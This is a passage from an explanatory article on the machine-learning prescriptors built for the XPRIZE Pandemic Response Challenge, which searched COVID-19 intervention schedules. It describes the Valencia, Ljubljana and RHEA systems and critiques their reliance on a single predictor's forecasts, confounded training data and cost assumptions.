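For Italy on 18 May 2020, the prescriptor at one end of the front kept every measure at its strictest level. The one at the other end lifted everything, and predicted cases rose very rapidly. A third, between them, lifted most rules but kept schools and workplaces closed, and predicted cases still fell, only a little more slowly. A fourth also opened workplaces, and predicted cases began to rise. The team saw the same pattern in Brazil, Iran and the United States and concluded that schools and workplaces mattered most, because people spend long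 periods indoors there with the same group.

That explanation is plausible, but the search adds little evidence for it. The prescriptors learned from the NPI-LSTM, which was trained on months when most governments closed schools and workplaces along with nearly everything else. The result also depends on how cost is defined. The search used total strictness, to which closing all but essential workplaces adds 3, the same as closing all schools and one less than closing the borders. Janko's team instead used estimates of lost output, which put the loss during a full workplace closure at 22 percent of GDP, compared with 3.9 percent for schools and 1.4 percent for public events. With these estimates and social costs included, workplace closing was among the least efficient measures.

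Some prescriptors also alternated between opening workplaces one week and partly closing them the next. Miikkulainen's team called this creative and read it as a hint that partial opening could work, since a prescriptor, unlike a real government, could not propose better ventilation or mixed remote and in-person work. Portugal and France later used weekly patterns for a time. But the training data of May 2020 contained hardly any alternation from which the NPI-LSTM could have learned its effect, and the cost measure ignored the burden that changing the rules every week would place on families and employers.

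The team also considered Britain on 16 March 2020, when the government was only recommending working from home and cancelling public events. One prescriptor's policy was to close schools that day, and the NPI-LSTM predicted that this would have led to far fewer cases than actually occurred, without a full lockdown. Acting early helps when an epidemic grows exponentially, but the data barely covered this combination of policies, so they offer little evidence on whether closing schools alone would have been enough.

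### The XPRIZE prescriptors

In the second phase of the XPRIZE competition, teams wrote programs called prescriptors. For any region, period and set of costs, a prescriptor had to propose up to ten policy schedules that offered different compromises between cases and cost. There are about 10^620 possible schedules for 90 days in one region, so no program could try them all. According to XPRIZE's *Pandemic Response Challenge*, the organisers chose the Valencia and Ljubljana teams from 48 finalists in 17 countries, and each team received $250,000.

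The Valencia prescriptor relied on R_n synchronization. For each combination of NPIs it tested, the team stored the long-run ratio and the predicted cases after 20 and 60 days in a table. Given a set of costs, the program could look up the combinations on the Pareto front. A second, simpler method set measures to their strictest level one at a time, in descending order of importance divided by cost. The program then combined the selected policies into schedules with blocks of at least 14 days, favoring schedules with few changes because each change has a social cost.

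Lozano and colleagues compared the full prescriptor with this second method alone and with a plain greedy rule. In the shortest test, the full prescriptor's plans dominated another method's plan 927 times and were dominated 47 times. The second method's plans dominated 921 times and were dominated 114 times, so most of the success came from identifying which measures changed the standard predictor's forecasts. The greedy rule's plans dominated 127 times and were dominated 1,814 times.

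The Ljubljana team also used an evolutionary algorithm, but evolved schedules directly instead of networks that react to cases. In the later version by Janko and colleagues, the algorithm sets the allowed cost for each two-week block, and a table gives the combination of NPIs with the lowest expected infections for that cost. Blocks of 14 days gave better results than shorter ones, which created too many possible schedules for the algorithm to search well. Most of the resulting plans started strict and relaxed later.

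Their ranking of measures by value for money depends heavily on its inputs. Public information campaigns were among the most efficient, but the team had set the campaigns' effect by hand and assumed that they cost the least of the twelve measures. The cost figures came largely from Western countries, and the researchers wrote that they could justify the order of the social costs more solidly than the numbers.

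### Combining 169 prescriptors

After the competition, Meyerson and colleagues built a system called RHEA (Realizing Human Expertise through AI) from the entries. The 169 prescriptors came from teams that included epidemiologists, policy experts and data scientists, and were written in ways that no program could combine directly. So the researchers trained a neural network to imitate each one, using about 212,000 examples of what the original had prescribed. They added random networks to the imitations to make a population of 200, and ran the evolutionary algorithm for 100 generations. The task was to prescribe 90 days of policy from 12 February 2021 for the 20 regions with the most deaths.

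The evolved schedules dominated about 75 percent of the best imitations. Evolution from random networks did much worse, so the experts' ideas helped the search. Some teams with unimpressive scores contributed a surprising amount to the final result. RHEA's schedules usually used fewer measures than real governments did, and some changed them more often than any entry had, frequently in a weekly rhythm.

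The comparison with human experts relied on imperfect imitations, whose ranking had a correlation of about 0.7 with that of the originals. RHEA's advantage over the imitations may therefore come partly from recovering what was lost in the copying. The improvement, like the competition scores, was measured only in the forecasts of one standard predictor.

### Schedules scored on a predictor

No government ran these schedules in an experiment. The original method was meant to run in a loop, with a government applying a prescription, the outcome joining the training data, and the predictor improving. Miikkulainen's team noted that the step of applying the prescription was missing. The Valencian government used the winning team's predictor, but Lozano and colleagues wrote that they could not test the prescriptor against ground truth.

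Searching for the best policy makes this gap worse, because the search tends to select policies whose effects the predictor gets wrong. Suppose R_0 is 2, and closing schools and limiting gatherings each multiply transmission by 0.7, so together they bring R_t to 0.98. If governments always used both at once, a predictor can attribute the whole effect to closing schools and still match every past case count. A search will then select closing schools without limiting gatherings, because the predictor gives the same R_t of 0.98 with half the restrictions. The true R_t would be 1.4, and with a generation interval of five days, infections would grow more than sevenfold in a month.

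The NPI-LSTM's built-in rule about stricter policy does not prevent this, because a search can still drop any measure whose effect the network underestimates.

Random errors can mislead a search even without confounding. Suppose 1,000 schedules would all lead to 1,000 cases a day, and a predictor has a typical error of 20 percent for each. The lowest forecast will probably be about 350 cases. A team that picks that schedule will report a 65 percent reduction, although the real reduction will be zero. In practice the effect should be smaller because similar schedules share much of their error, but it could still be large in a search through tens of thousands of schedules.

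Janko and colleagues compared their plans with what governments had actually done in 50 periods of 60 days. The plans did better in all 50 when the same model also predicted the outcome of the real policy, and in 47 when the team used recorded infections instead. On average, a plan could match the real number of infections at 47 percent lower cost, or match the cost with 69 percent fewer infections. But the plans' results were always forecasts from the model that had selected the plans. Governments may well have missed large improvements, but we can't tell from these percentages how large. The team limited its claim to plans evaluated "with our methodology".

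A competition also gives teams an incentive to tailor their methods to the predictor that scores them. All finalists knew which predictor this would be, and the Valencia team based its central idea on a regularity in that program. This was a sensible way to win, and using one predictor gave every team the same test, but a high score therefore measured skill at controlling the standard predictor.

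### Prescriptors as decision support

The researchers proposed a limited role for their systems. Miikkulainen and colleagues wanted officials to choose from the Pareto front, change a plan by hand and see the new forecast at once. They also suggested replacing the networks with readable rules so that users could see the reasons for a recommendation. The Ljubljana team put a tool of this kind online for Slovenia. Meyerson and colleagues warned that errors can compound when a government follows a schedule developed using a predictor, that costs need adjusting for each region, and that nobody had yet tested their system with real users. They also said bad actors might use such a system to justify their decisions, and asked for outside oversight.

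In that role, the tools have advantages over discussing three options in a meeting. They can show that, under the government's own assumptions, a proposed plan would lead to more cases and cost more than another. A government using them must also write those assumptions down, including how many additional infections it would accept to avoid a week of school closures.

The danger of exploiting one predictor's errors is partly avoidable. Miikkulainen's team suggested using several predictors, including compartmental ones, and having the prescriptor account for uncertainty. A network like the NPI-LSTM trains in five minutes, so a team could train many that fit past data equally well and discard any plan that does well under only some of them. A separately built simulator, such as EpiWorld, could further check the plans. None of this helps if every model has learned the same error from the same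 confounded data.

Governments would have to produce better data before the learned effects could guide policy. In the model of Flaxman and colleagues, a clear signal from one country is enough to inform the estimate for every country. A government that already plans to lift four measures could lift them three weeks apart, in a different order in different regions. It would learn more about their separate effects this way than from a search through millions of simulated schedules.
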